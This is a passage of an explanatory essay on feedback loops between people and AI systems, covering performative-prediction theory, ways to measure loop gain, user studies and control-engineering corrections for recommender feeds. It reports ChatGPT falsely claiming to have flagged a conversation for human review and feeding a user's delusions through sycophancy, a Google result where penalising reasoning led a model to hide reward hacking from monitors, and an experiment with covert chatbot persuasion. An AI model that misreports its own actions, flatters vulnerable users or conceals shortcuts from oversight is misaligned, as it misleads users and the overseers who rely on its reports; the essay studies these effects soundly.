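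Brooks's attempts to alert OpenAI also failed. When he demanded that ChatGPT report itself, he got a reply that it had marked the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. He then wrote to the company's support staff, who told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and suggested giving bad replies a thumbs-down. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved responses to people in distress and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

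The classifier rates come from a single conversation, which Adler chose because it had gone badly wrong. They don't show how often the same classifiers would flag harmless conversations, and if ChatGPT agreed with everybody 85 per cent of the time, the flag would be useless as an alarm. A much cruder sensor, such as a timer, might have worked. Brooks spent about 300 hours on the conversation over three weeks to a month, or 10 to 14 hours a day, which a timer could have detected without analysing the text. Some people who spend that many hours are just working, so the timer would justify suggesting a break but not much more.

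Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's own figures to know how common such cases are. Georgetown Law criticises the company for not describing in detail how it identifies problematic exchanges, and for warning that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. If the method changes between two measurements, a lower figure may not mean that fewer people are in trouble.

### Google's reasoning penalty

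A sensor can also stop working because somebody tries to improve its readings. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

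Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common over the same training. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If both figures are fair proxies, the amount of discussion per shortcut fell to 0.39/1.26, or about 31 per cent of its original level, so the sensor lost more than two-thirds of its sensitivity.

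Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the first. Both were small experiments, not production runs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models.

A thermostat also acts on its sensor's reading. This normally does no harm, because the heater can raise the reading only by warming the room. But a thermometer hung directly above the heater would soon read 20 °C in a cold room. The penalty had a similar flaw, because the model could reduce it by changing what it wrote without changing its behaviour. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

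Developers of chatbots face the same choice when a classifier flags a conversation. They can use the flag to suggest a break or bring in a human reviewer, neither of which changes the model's weights. They can also use it as a penalty in training, which might make the model less sycophantic or might just produce flattery that the classifier doesn't detect. The classifier's scores would improve either way. To find out which had happened, developers would need a second measure that isn't used in training, such as human review of a random sample of conversations, including ones the classifier didn't flag.

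## Estimating how strong the loop is and how much margin it has

A designer who can measure both the users and the software can estimate how strongly each responds to the other. A theory called performative prediction already covers the slowest loop, retraining. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a navigation app that predicts an empty road may fill it with drivers. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, built this idea into the standard mathematics of machine learning and proved a condition under which repeated retraining settles down.

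### When retraining settles

In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data that depend on θ. The developers then choose new parameters that minimise the average loss (a penalty for prediction errors) on those data, deploy the new model, and repeat. The result depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. "How far" means the least average distance that the data points would have to travel to turn the old distribution into the new one.
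- The smoothness, β, is how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A sharply curved loss has a minimum that is hard to shift.

Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

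The ratio is only an upper limit, so a value above 1 doesn't prove that a particular system is unstable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that convergence can fail if any of the three assumptions fails, not that it must. The ratio also leaves out the sign of the feedback, so it doesn't distinguish a self-defeating traffic forecast from a self-fulfilling recommendation.

Suppose a video platform predicts how many hours a week people will watch some type of video. They would watch for 1 hour without the platform's influence, but each predicted hour leads the platform to promote the videos enough to add 0.8 hours. Each retrained prediction is 1 hour plus 0.8 times the previous one. Starting from zero, the predictions are 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and 3.36, and they eventually settle at 5, five times the value without influence. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the ratio equals the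 sensitivity, 0.8. The gain margin is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

At 5, the model is accurate because it predicts five hours and people watch for five hours. Retraining therefore leaves it unchanged, even though people watch four of those hours only because of the promotion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. They point out that stability is easy to check by collecting data under the current model, fitting a new one, and seeing whether it does better. But those data provide little information about how a different model would perform once people had responded to it.

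### A stable model and the best model

In this theory, the best model is the one with the lowest error after people have responded. In the video example, the best model is also the stable one if the spread of watching times stays constant. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and the same example can be told with clicks. Suppose that, without any influence from predictions, a reader clicks on 70 per cent of sports stories and 30 per cent of business stories. Each prediction then moves the real rate away from 50 per cent, by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50.

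The stable model predicts 75 per cent for sports, and the reader does click on 75 per cent. The best model predicts 83 per cent, and the reader clicks on only 77. It is wrong about the rate, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggeration makes the reader more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. (If μ is the bias without influence, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the best is μ/(1 − 2ε).)

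So "best" here means best for the forecaster. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting people as they are, from steering, or moving them to where they are easier to fit. A developer who looks past stability for lower error may be rewarding steering. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that all stable and best models lie close together when the sensitivity is low, so there is little to gain from steering people who barely respond.

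### What the 2026 papers change

The original theorem requires a weak influence that varies smoothly, but many institutions act on thresholds. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff, the students' real chances jump at that cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses an extreme case in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is 0.5 or lower and 0 if it is higher. No single prediction is stable, and a model retrained on only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on the whole history instead gives predictions of 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5.

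Farina and Perdomo prove a much more general result that holds however people respond. If the developer deploys models picked at random from those produced by any "no-regret" learning rule, the mixture is stable on average. A rule is no-regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and ordinary gradient descent qualifies when the loss is convex. The randomness is necessary because, when εβ/γ exceeds 1, a single stable model may be practically impossible to compute, and under some kinds of response none exists.

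This result establishes more about prediction error than about people. It prevents a runaway loop in the sense that developers have no reason to keep replacing their models, but it doesn't limit how far users have moved by then. A stable mixture, like a stable model, also need not be the best one.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies the same kind of recursion as the 1 + 0.8 example, but with a prediction for every item. The 1 corresponds to a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, and the 0.8 to the model's own influence. Hardt proves that retraining with a large enough penalty on big predictions converges even when the influence is far above 1, and that the final predictions are proportional to the stable signal. If clicks depend 90 per cent on ranking and 10 per cent on quality, retraining should eventually rank videos by quality.

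That is reassuring for a ranking but less so for a person, because the person's five hours of viewing depend on the scale, which the theorem leaves open. The ranking is safe only if the influence is equally strong for every item, as Hardt's extension to unequal influence implies. Suppose one video has quality 1 and influence 0.5, and another has quality 0.8 and influence 0.8. Without a penalty they settle at 2 and 4, so the worse video ranks higher because people respond more to its promotion.

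The same paper applies the idea to language models that developers retrain on a mixture of human text and text from the previous model. If the synthetic share is λ, each round multiplies the model's distance from the human source by λ, so λ is the loop gain. Even with 90 per cent synthetic text, the distance halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all their old data and a tenth of each new batch is human, halving the remaining distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

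These results assume unlimited data, a perfect fit in every round, and a human source that stays fixed. If people pick up phrases and opinions from chatbots, some of the text counted as human also carries the model's influence, and the true gain is higher than λ.

### Reading the gain from successive versions

Hardt also shows how to find the gain without waiting for the loop to settle. In the video example, the first three retrained values are 1, 1.8 and 2.44. The steps between them are 0.8 and 0.64, so the gain is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. The final value is therefore (1.8 − 0.8 × 1)/(1 − 0.8) = 5. A company that kept its old models could do this calculation in an afternoon.

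This method fails if the environment changes in the meantime, as Hardt acknowledges. Suppose that a new series makes the videos slightly more popular just before the last retraining, so that people would now watch for 1.1 hours without any promotion. The third value becomes 2.54, the estimated gain rises to 0.925, and the predicted final value is 11.7, while the true one is 5.5. A 10% outside change has more than doubled the forecast, and it can't be detected from the three values alone.

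### Estimating the gain with people

A feed's effects are hard to separate from its readers' existing interests using logs alone, so the designer needs to introduce a change of known size and timing. *Actions Have Consequences (2026)* argues that, for the same reason, detecting whether predictions alter outcomes requires such interventions.

For a loop between people and software, the procedure has five steps:

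1. Define the loop, the units and the length of a round.
2. Change the system's output by a known amount for a random half of the users.
3. Measure how far those users move compared with the rest. Dividing by the size of the change gives the first link.
4. Update one copy of the system on each group's behaviour and compare the two copies' outputs. Dividing the difference by the users' movement gives the second link.
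5. Multiply the links.

Suppose a feed shows half its readers 10 percentage points more politics, and politics then makes up 4 points more of what they choose to read elsewhere. The gain from feed to readers is 4/10, or 0.4. If a copy of the feed retrained on those readers shows 8 points more politics than a copy retrained on the other half, the gain from readers to feed is 8/4, or 2. The loop gain is the product of the two, 0.8.

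Step 3 is usually the easier measurement, and researchers make it in several ways. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses the share of people in a sample who changed their behaviour because of a prediction, such as drivers who took another route. This share is simple to count, but it omits how much each person's behaviour changed, so it can't serve as a link by itself. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, compare a model's errors on the data that two different deployed models produce, which is much easier than comparing whole distributions.

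Multiplying the links gives the wrong loop gain if people carry part of their deviation into the next round. In the toy feed from the first section, if the content matches the reader exactly, the links are 0.1 and 1, and their product is 0.1, which looks safe. The actual loop gain is 1, because the reader also keeps nine-tenths of the old deviation. The designer can either measure the fraction people keep and add it to the product, or hold a change in content until people stop changing and then measure the first link. In the toy feed, the second method raises both the first link and the product to 1. It correctly shows whether the gain is above or below 1, but not how fast deviations grow or shrink.

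The estimate also needs an error range. Suppose the standard errors are 0.05 on the first link (0.4) and 0.2 on the second (2), which is 12.5 and 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(12.5² + 10²), or 16 per cent, which gives the gain a standard error of 0.13. The 95 per cent interval then looks like this:

| | Loop gain | Gain margin | Long-run effect of a constant push of 1 |
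|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.55 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| Best estimate | 0.80 | 1.25 | 5 |
| High end | 1.05 | 0.95 | Grows without limit |

The estimates of both links are fairly precise by the standards of social science, but the experiment can't rule out instability. Repeating it with four times as many people would narrow the estimated gain to between 0.67 and 0.93. That would settle whether the loop is stable, but the long-run effect could still be anywhere from about 3 to more than 13. A designer should therefore act on the high end of the range, especially because some users will have a higher gain than the average.

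Retraining also complicates estimation, because each model changes the data used for the next estimate. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, prove a central limit theorem for this situation, which lets developers put valid confidence intervals on the retrained parameters. Zhong and colleagues prove convergence when their bound on the gain is below 1 with unlimited data, but need it below 0.5 with a finite sample, which amounts to a gain margin of 2. The video example converges but would not meet the finite-sample condition.

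### Both links, once round

Nobody has yet published results from applying the full procedure to a large commercial system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports the closest experiment, which measured both links, but only once each.

Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.08 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65.33 per cent of new arrays as more sad. A new group of 50 people then judged arrays, saw the network's answer after each one, and could change their own. Before they had seen any of the network's answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the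 time. Once they began seeing its answers, their first judgement of each array, made before they saw the network's, was "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average and 61.44 per cent in the last block.

The network amplified a bias of 3.08 points to 15.33, a gain of about 5. People took on 6.4 of those 15.33 points, a gain of about 0.42. Multiplying the two gives a loop gain of 2.1, or 3.7 using the last block alone. When people replaced the network in the chain, the bias did not grow detectably.

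Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they never retrained the network on the second group's answers, so applying a gain above 2 to a second trip round the loop is an extrapolation. The first group's bias is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 6 points, which alone would allow a round-trip gain from about 1.1 to 6. People who worked without the network tended to lose their initial bias with practice, and a longer experiment would have to measure whether that self-correction continues under repeated exposure to the network.

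The more useful finding for a designer is that the strength of the network's link depended heavily on its data. With labels that were 97 per cent accurate and had a 3-point bias, the network reproduced that bias. With random labels and the same small bias, it answered "more sad" every time, a bias of 50 points. Noisy data contains little else to learn, so the network learns the bias. Cleaner labels could therefore reduce the loop gain without changing the users.

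The human link varied as well. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by about 25 percentage points. Over five blocks, their own estimates shifted upward by about 5 points, or 0.2 of the algorithm's bias. An accurate algorithm reduced their errors. People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were equally large, so asking users how much a system affects them is a poor way to estimate this link.

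### One link, at several doses

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured only the effect of AI on people, but it controlled the size of the change in the AI's behaviour unusually well. The researchers used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that they can add or subtract at a chosen strength to alter one trait. They altered relationship-seeking, which includes warmth, humour and claims of lived experience. A separate study of 297 people confirmed that equal steps in strength produced roughly equal steps in perceived behaviour.

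Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five levels of AI friendliness, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly), for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1. The link between strength and attachment is therefore positive below the peak and negative above it, so any single estimate of the link is valid only near the strength at which it was measured. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a strength of 0.28, where attachment is still rising. A developer who kept adjusting a model towards whatever users found most engaging would reach a stable equilibrium at about 0.5, where attachment is greatest.

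The answer also depended on what they measured and when. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the sessions, and it increased faster with the friendlier models. A one-session test would have overestimated the lasting appeal and missed much of the attachment. After four weeks, the friendlier models had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

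There is no estimate of the return link, from users' attachment back to the models' behavior, because the models did not adapt as attachment grew. Kirk and colleagues found that people who were sadder about parting also intended to seek more AI companionship, which is what a reinforcing loop would produce. But lonely people might score highly on both, so we can't use the correlation to estimate the return link's strength, the second factor in the loop gain.

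### One link, in ordinary use

Laboratory measurements of a link also depend on the message reaching the person. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when that isn't guaranteed. They built a chatbot platform and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified version, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

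Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point (95 per cent interval from −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation moved it by 21.

Much of the difference came from delivery. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But even on the people it reached, the covert instruction had an implied effect of only about 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This estimate accounts for the fact that the instruction increased the share of people who received at least one of its arguments by 51 percentage points. A passing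 remark is probably a much weaker stimulus, since the sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Velez and colleagues also measured how much of a shift in opinion persists, which designers need to know. In an earlier test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the same proportion faded each week, people kept about 84 per cent of the change from one week to the next.

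Like the steering experiment, this one tested a single link rather than a loop, because the chatbot's instructions stayed the same however people reacted. People in the covert group were less willing to keep using the platform, which hints at an opposing link, but their actual use did not fall detectably.

The small effect is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift a population's politics by changing an instruction to its chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about loops that reinforce what a user already thinks, because the chatbot in this experiment argued against people's views on a subject they seldom raised. In the Brooks conversation, ChatGPT mostly agreed with the user on a subject he had raised himself.

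## Choosing a correction: feedback, damping, limits and exploration

Once designers know roughly how strong a feedback loop is, they still have to choose how to correct it. Engineers have a few standard tools, each suited to a different fault.

Any correction has to keep working for as long as the loop runs. Suppose a one-off campaign removes nine-tenths of a deviation in a loop with a gain of 1.1. Within 25 rounds, the deviation is back to its old size. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly point out that a one-time fix for unfair recommendations may fail because the loop that produced the unfairness is still running and can produce it again.

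### Proportional, integral and derivative correction

One of the most widely used controllers adds together three responses to the error, the gap between a measurement and its target. *Physical AI* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph on machines that act in the physical world, describes them as responses to the present error, its accumulated history and its trend.

Proportional correction pushes back by K times the present deviation. Suppose a reader's interest in crime stories follows the one-variable loop with a gain of 0.9 and a constant push of 1, so that it settles 10 points above its baseline. The correction changes the gain to 0.9 − K:

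| K | New gain | Long-run deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.63, after some swings |
| 2 | −1.1 | Swings ever wider |

Proportional control shrinks the deviation caused by a constant push but never removes it, because the controller pushes back only while some error remains. This is why a robot with a proportional controller climbs a slope at less than its target speed. Raising K reduces the remaining error, but the loop stops settling when K reaches 1.9, and just below that limit the error is still half a point. Even so, proportional control is the first tool to try against a runaway loop. If the gain is 1.2, any K between 0.2 and 2.2 makes the loop stable.

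Integral correction pushes back by a fraction of the sum of all past errors, so the push keeps growing until the error is gone. If the designer combines K = 0.4 with an integral correction of 0.1 times the running total, the reader's deviation peaks at 1.46 in the third week, falls to 0.31 by the tenth and ends at zero. Integral correction suits slow drift from a lasting cause, such as a small permanent bias in a ranking. But it makes overshoot more likely, and it can have side effects on particular groups if the target is an average over all users.

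Integral correction typically fails through windup, in which the total keeps growing after the correction has reached its limit. Suppose a feed can cut political posts by at most 10 points, and an eight-week election campaign keeps readers 5 points above the target. With an integral factor of 0.5, the calculated cut reaches 20 points. After the election, readers drop to 5 points below the target, but the calculated cut falls by only 2.5 points a week, so the feed keeps making the full 10-point cut for another four weeks. The usual remedy is to stop adding to the total while the correction is at its limit.

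Derivative correction responds to how fast the error is changing, so it can slow a rapid rise before the error gets large. It does nothing about a large but steady error, and it magnifies noise. The difference between two weekly counts that average 10 varies by about 4.2 by chance, which would hide a real rise of 0.5 a week. Smoothing the counts first would help, but it would also delay the early warning that is the main reason to use derivative correction.

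### Damping and slower updates

With damping, each update moves only a fraction h of the way from the present state to the one the loop prescribes. The next deviation is then 1 − h times the present one plus h times what it would otherwise have been, which changes the multiplier from g to:

1 − h + hg = 1 − h(1 − g)

| h | Overcorrecting loop, g = −1.5 | Stable reinforcing loop, g = 0.9 | Runaway loop, g = 1.2 |
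|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | −1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

The overcorrecting loop settles for any h below 0.8, and at h = 0.4 it settles at once. The runaway loop's multiplier is 1 + 0.2h, which exceeds 1 for any positive h. Damping can lengthen the deviation's doubling time from about 4 rounds to 35, but only a lower gain or an opposing correction can stop the growth.

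The middle column shows how much damping can slow convergence. *Computing Stationary Equilibria in Measure-Dependent Markov Systems* (2026) gives the same formula for the convergence of processes that would settle without damping. At g = 0.9, halving each step increases the time to get within 5 per cent of the final value from 29 rounds to 59. Damping doesn't change the final value, so it is a poor remedy for a loop that is stable but settles somewhere harmful.

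In practice the designer may not know g. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* with neural networks that repeatedly process their own output and sometimes circle around an answer without reaching it. They cut h by a fixed proportion whenever a set number of rounds passes without progress towards settling, and they prove that a small enough h works near an equilibrium if g is below 1. (When several quantities affect one another, g can be a complex number, and the condition applies to its real part.) The rule would also help diagnose a runaway loop, because repeated cuts would only slow its growth. But a round takes a fraction of a second in a neural network and perhaps a month in retraining, so two cuts, each made after five rounds without progress, could take most of a year.

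Developers can also smooth retraining by using the last two rounds of data, not just the latest. In the one-variable loop, this widens the range of stable gains from (−1, 1) to (−2, 1), so it too helps only with overcorrection. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. Under their assumptions, averaging two rounds guarantees convergence if an upper limit on the gain is below about 1.155, compared with 1 when using only the latest round. Since that is an upper limit, the result doesn't imply that a reinforcing loop with a true gain of 1.1 would settle. Averaging more than two rounds gave weaker guarantees.

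Slower updates need more rounds, and rounds can be scarce. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method uses each deployment to rule out a large part of the remaining possibilities, and ends with a random mixture of models that is stable on average however strong the loop is. The number of deployments grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so reducing the error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only doubles it. But it also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the method is more practical for a model with ten parameters than for one with a billion. Like their earlier result on mixtures, this one doesn't limit how far users move.

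### Exploration and other ways to lower the gain

Exploration replaces some personalised posts with ones the system would not otherwise have picked. Suppose a share s of the posts in the toy feed is random and averages out at the reader's baseline. If the feed used to respond to a deviation with content k times as far from the baseline, its average response is now k(1 − s) times as far, and the loop is stable if that factor is below 1. At k = 1.2, a little over a sixth of the posts must be random. At k = 2, more than half must be, which few readers would tolerate. Exploration can therefore stabilise a weak runaway with fairly few random posts, but a strong one needs another correction as well.

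Exploration also supplies the variation that designers need to learn about a well-controlled loop. But as *Physical AI* points out for robots, deliberate variation can conflict with comfort or safety. For example, exploring by showing a distressed teenager random posts about self-harm would be reckless. A more ordinary failure is that readers skip the random posts, which then make up a smaller share of what they read than the designer intended and so have less effect on the gain.

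Retraining has a similar remedy. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if the model can't influence some fraction of the data, the upper limit on the gain falls by that fraction. For example, if the model can't influence a quarter of the data, a limit of 1.2 falls to 0.9. The model still has some influence on clicks on random posts, because the people who click have already been reading the feed. It has less influence on data from a long-run holdout group.

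An opposing correction can be applied only where the loop is unstable. In *Stabilizing the parquet problem*, Eßl, Rohshap and colleagues (2026) solve equations about interacting electrons by feeding each approximate answer back in to get the next. Sometimes the iteration moves away from the correct answer and no damping can make it settle there, so they reverse the update in the unstable directions only. With g = 1.2, a full step in reverse changes the multiplier to 0.8. With g = 0.5, it would change a stable multiplier to 1.5, so the method requires knowing which directions are unstable. It also requires a starting point fairly near the answer. A feed could apply the same idea by showing less of the few topics in which a reader's interest keeps escalating and leaving the others alone.

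### Caps, rate limits and dead zones

A cap limits how far a variable can move, which is useful when a designer knows what level is harmful but can't estimate the gain. Suppose the toy feed doubles every deviation, which gives a gain of 1.1, but can't show content more than 0.3 from the baseline. Small deviations still grow, but the reader's opinion stops at 0.3 because it can't become more extreme than the content. If nothing else restrains the loop, many users will end up at the limit. A cap also treats someone who is deliberately researching a subject the same as someone who has drifted into it.

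A rate limit restricts how fast something can change. Lippi tested one on a neural network that kept learning while it helped to control a simulated joint, measuring error as the average squared distance from the intended path. The ordinary controller had an error of 0.20 without a network, and adding a network with a limit on the size of each update reduced it to 0.0044. An aggressive learning rate without the limit produced an error of 19.3 because the network overreacted to passing disturbances. A learning rate that was too low also did worse than no network, with an error of 0.71, so slower learning is not necessarily safer. That last average varied a great deal between runs, though, and a few bad ones probably account for much of it.

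A dead zone is a range of small errors that the controller ignores. People's sense of balance has similar thresholds, and Lippi suggests copying them to stop sensor noise from travelling round the loop. If a weekly count varies by about 3 through chance, a platform that reacts to any deviation above 6 will wrongly correct roughly 50,000 in every million users each week. Widening the zone to 9 reduces this to about 2,700, but a real deviation of 8 can then go uncorrected indefinitely.

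Users near the edge of the zone may also make the correction switch on and off every week. One solution is to use separate thresholds, so that a correction starts at 9 and stops only at 5. Another is to keep each setting for a minimum time.

### Delay

Suppose a correction responds to the deviation as it was d rounds ago:

next deviation = present deviation − k × (deviation d rounds ago)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied this loop in *PipeMare* (2019) because some methods of training neural networks calculate each correction from out-of-date weights. They proved that the loop is stable only if k is between 0 and 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1))). At a delay of ten steps, the upper limit is about 0.15, and in their simulation k = 0.2 made the values diverge. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives a stricter limit of d^d/(d + 1)^(d + 1),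 the largest k at which the response to a disturbance dies away without swinging to the other side.

| Delay d | Largest k for stability | Largest k without overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Suppose a chatbot company surveys its users about emotional dependence, and staff adjust a safeguard every week based on the results. The survey takes a month, so the results describe users as they were four weeks ago. If staff correct half of the reported deviation each week, the problem would halve weekly without a delay. With d = 4, however, a deviation that starts at 1 reaches −1.75 after six weeks, when the safeguard is far too strict, and 2.88 after fifteen, when it is far too lax. Staff keep correcting a problem they have already corrected because the effect of their first adjustment doesn't show up in the results for another month.

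The company could lower k to 0.08, which avoids overshoot but takes seven weeks to halve the deviation. Or it could correct half the deviation once and wait five weeks for the result, which is simpler and slightly faster. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) proves that, for a basic training method with delayed information, constant updating has no better guarantee than taking one step and waiting.

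For longer delays, the stability limit is close to 1.57/(d + 0.5), so doubling the delay roughly halves the largest stable correction. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) shows the same trade-off in the training of large language models. In its error bound, the delay is always multiplied by the step size, so smaller steps can make up for a longer delay. Another solution is a faster sensor, such as click data, though clicks measure dependence less directly than a survey does.

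### Bode's integral

Even a well-chosen correction has a limit that tuning cannot remove. Disturbances come at different speeds, from a scandal that lasts a day to a change in public mood that lasts years. For each speed, engineers calculate the sensitivity, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. At a sensitivity of 0.5, feedback halves the effect, and at 2 it doubles it.

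The engineer Hendrik Bode found that these factors have to balance. In a linear loop that would be stable without the correction, the logarithm of the sensitivity averages zero over all speeds. For example, if feedback halves disturbances over half the range, it must on average double them over the other half. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) proves the result for loops that run in discrete rounds, and quotes the control engineer Gunter Stein's name for it, "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

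In the one-variable loop, for example, a proportional correction of K = 0.5 reduces a gain of 0.5 to zero. A constant push of 1 then produces a deviation of 1 instead of 2. But if the push changes direction every round, the correction increases the deviation from 0.67 to 1 in either direction, because it removes what is left of the previous push, which the next push would have partly cancelled.

The trade-off is worse for a loop that is unstable on its own. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example of a magnetically levitated object whose deviation would grow by 22 per cent per step without control. With any stabilising linear controller, the average sensitivity (a geometric mean) is then 1.22 instead of 1. This is a good reason to lower the gain at its source, for instance by making the ranking less responsive, before adding a corrective loop.

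Bode's result is exact only for linear loops with fixed behaviour, so it can't predict how much a particular platform will amplify disturbances. A designer should still decide in advance where amplification would do least harm. For a feed, a little more variation from day to day is probably better than a drift that lasts months.

### Fast and slow loops

Two corrections that each work alone can also interfere with each other. Suppose the ranking within a session and the stored profile each correct for the full amount of the same 10-point deviation. The deviation becomes −10, then 10 again, and keeps alternating. If the profile makes only a tenth of its correction, each round multiplies the deviation by −0.1, so it shrinks to −1 after one round.

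Engineers put fast control loops inside slower ones. *Physical AI* describes robots in which the fastest loop controls electric current, the next controls velocity and the slowest controls position. It warns that separately tuned loops can destabilise the machine if their speeds are too close. As a rough rule, the slow loop should wait until the fast one has nearly settled. This slows learning, and in Lippi's simulation learning too slowly was itself a failure.

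### Planning ahead with a model

The corrections so far all respond to what has already happened. Model predictive control uses a model of the system to plan a sequence of actions that stays within stated limits, carries out only the first action, measures the result and plans again. It is useful when several limits apply at once or when the designer can predict a disturbance. For example, it could adjust a feed before a scheduled election, whereas a proportional controller would respond only after an error appeared.

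The main weakness is the reliance on a model, whose errors can compound. If the model uses a gain of 0.9 when the true value is 1, its forecast of the remaining deviation is only 10 per cent too low after one round. After ten rounds, it predicts that 35 per cent of the deviation will remain, when all of it will. Planning again each round reduces the effect of these errors, as does leaving a margin. If the limit on late-night use is 60 minutes and forecasts are often wrong by 10, the plan should aim for 50. The designer also has to decide what happens when no plan satisfies every limit or the calculation takes too long. *Physical AI* lists options such as keeping the previous command, switching to a backup controller and braking. A safety filter only checks and replaces individual actions, without planning the whole course.

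A controller that plans further ahead is better at reaching its target, but when it works with people, it can do so by changing them. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the software had an incentive to convert him only if it planned more than two steps ahead. Limits on influence therefore matter more as planning improves.

### From symptom to tool

| Symptom | How it looks | Tools to try first | What to avoid |
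|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | Changes in one direction, each larger than the last | Proportional correction, exploration or a less responsive ranking, with a cap as a backstop | Relying on damping, which only gains time |
| Oscillation | Overshoot to one side, then the other | Damping, a weaker correction, faster measurement, or waiting for each result | A stronger correction, or two loops at similar speeds |
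| Slow drift | A small, lasting push that carries the state far from its target | Integral correction that stops adding up errors at its limit | A dead zone wide enough to hide the drift |
| Noise | Irregular changes, with corrections that switch on and off | Smoothing, more data, or a dead zone with separate on and off thresholds | Derivative correction of unsmoothed data |

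## Control laws for recommender systems

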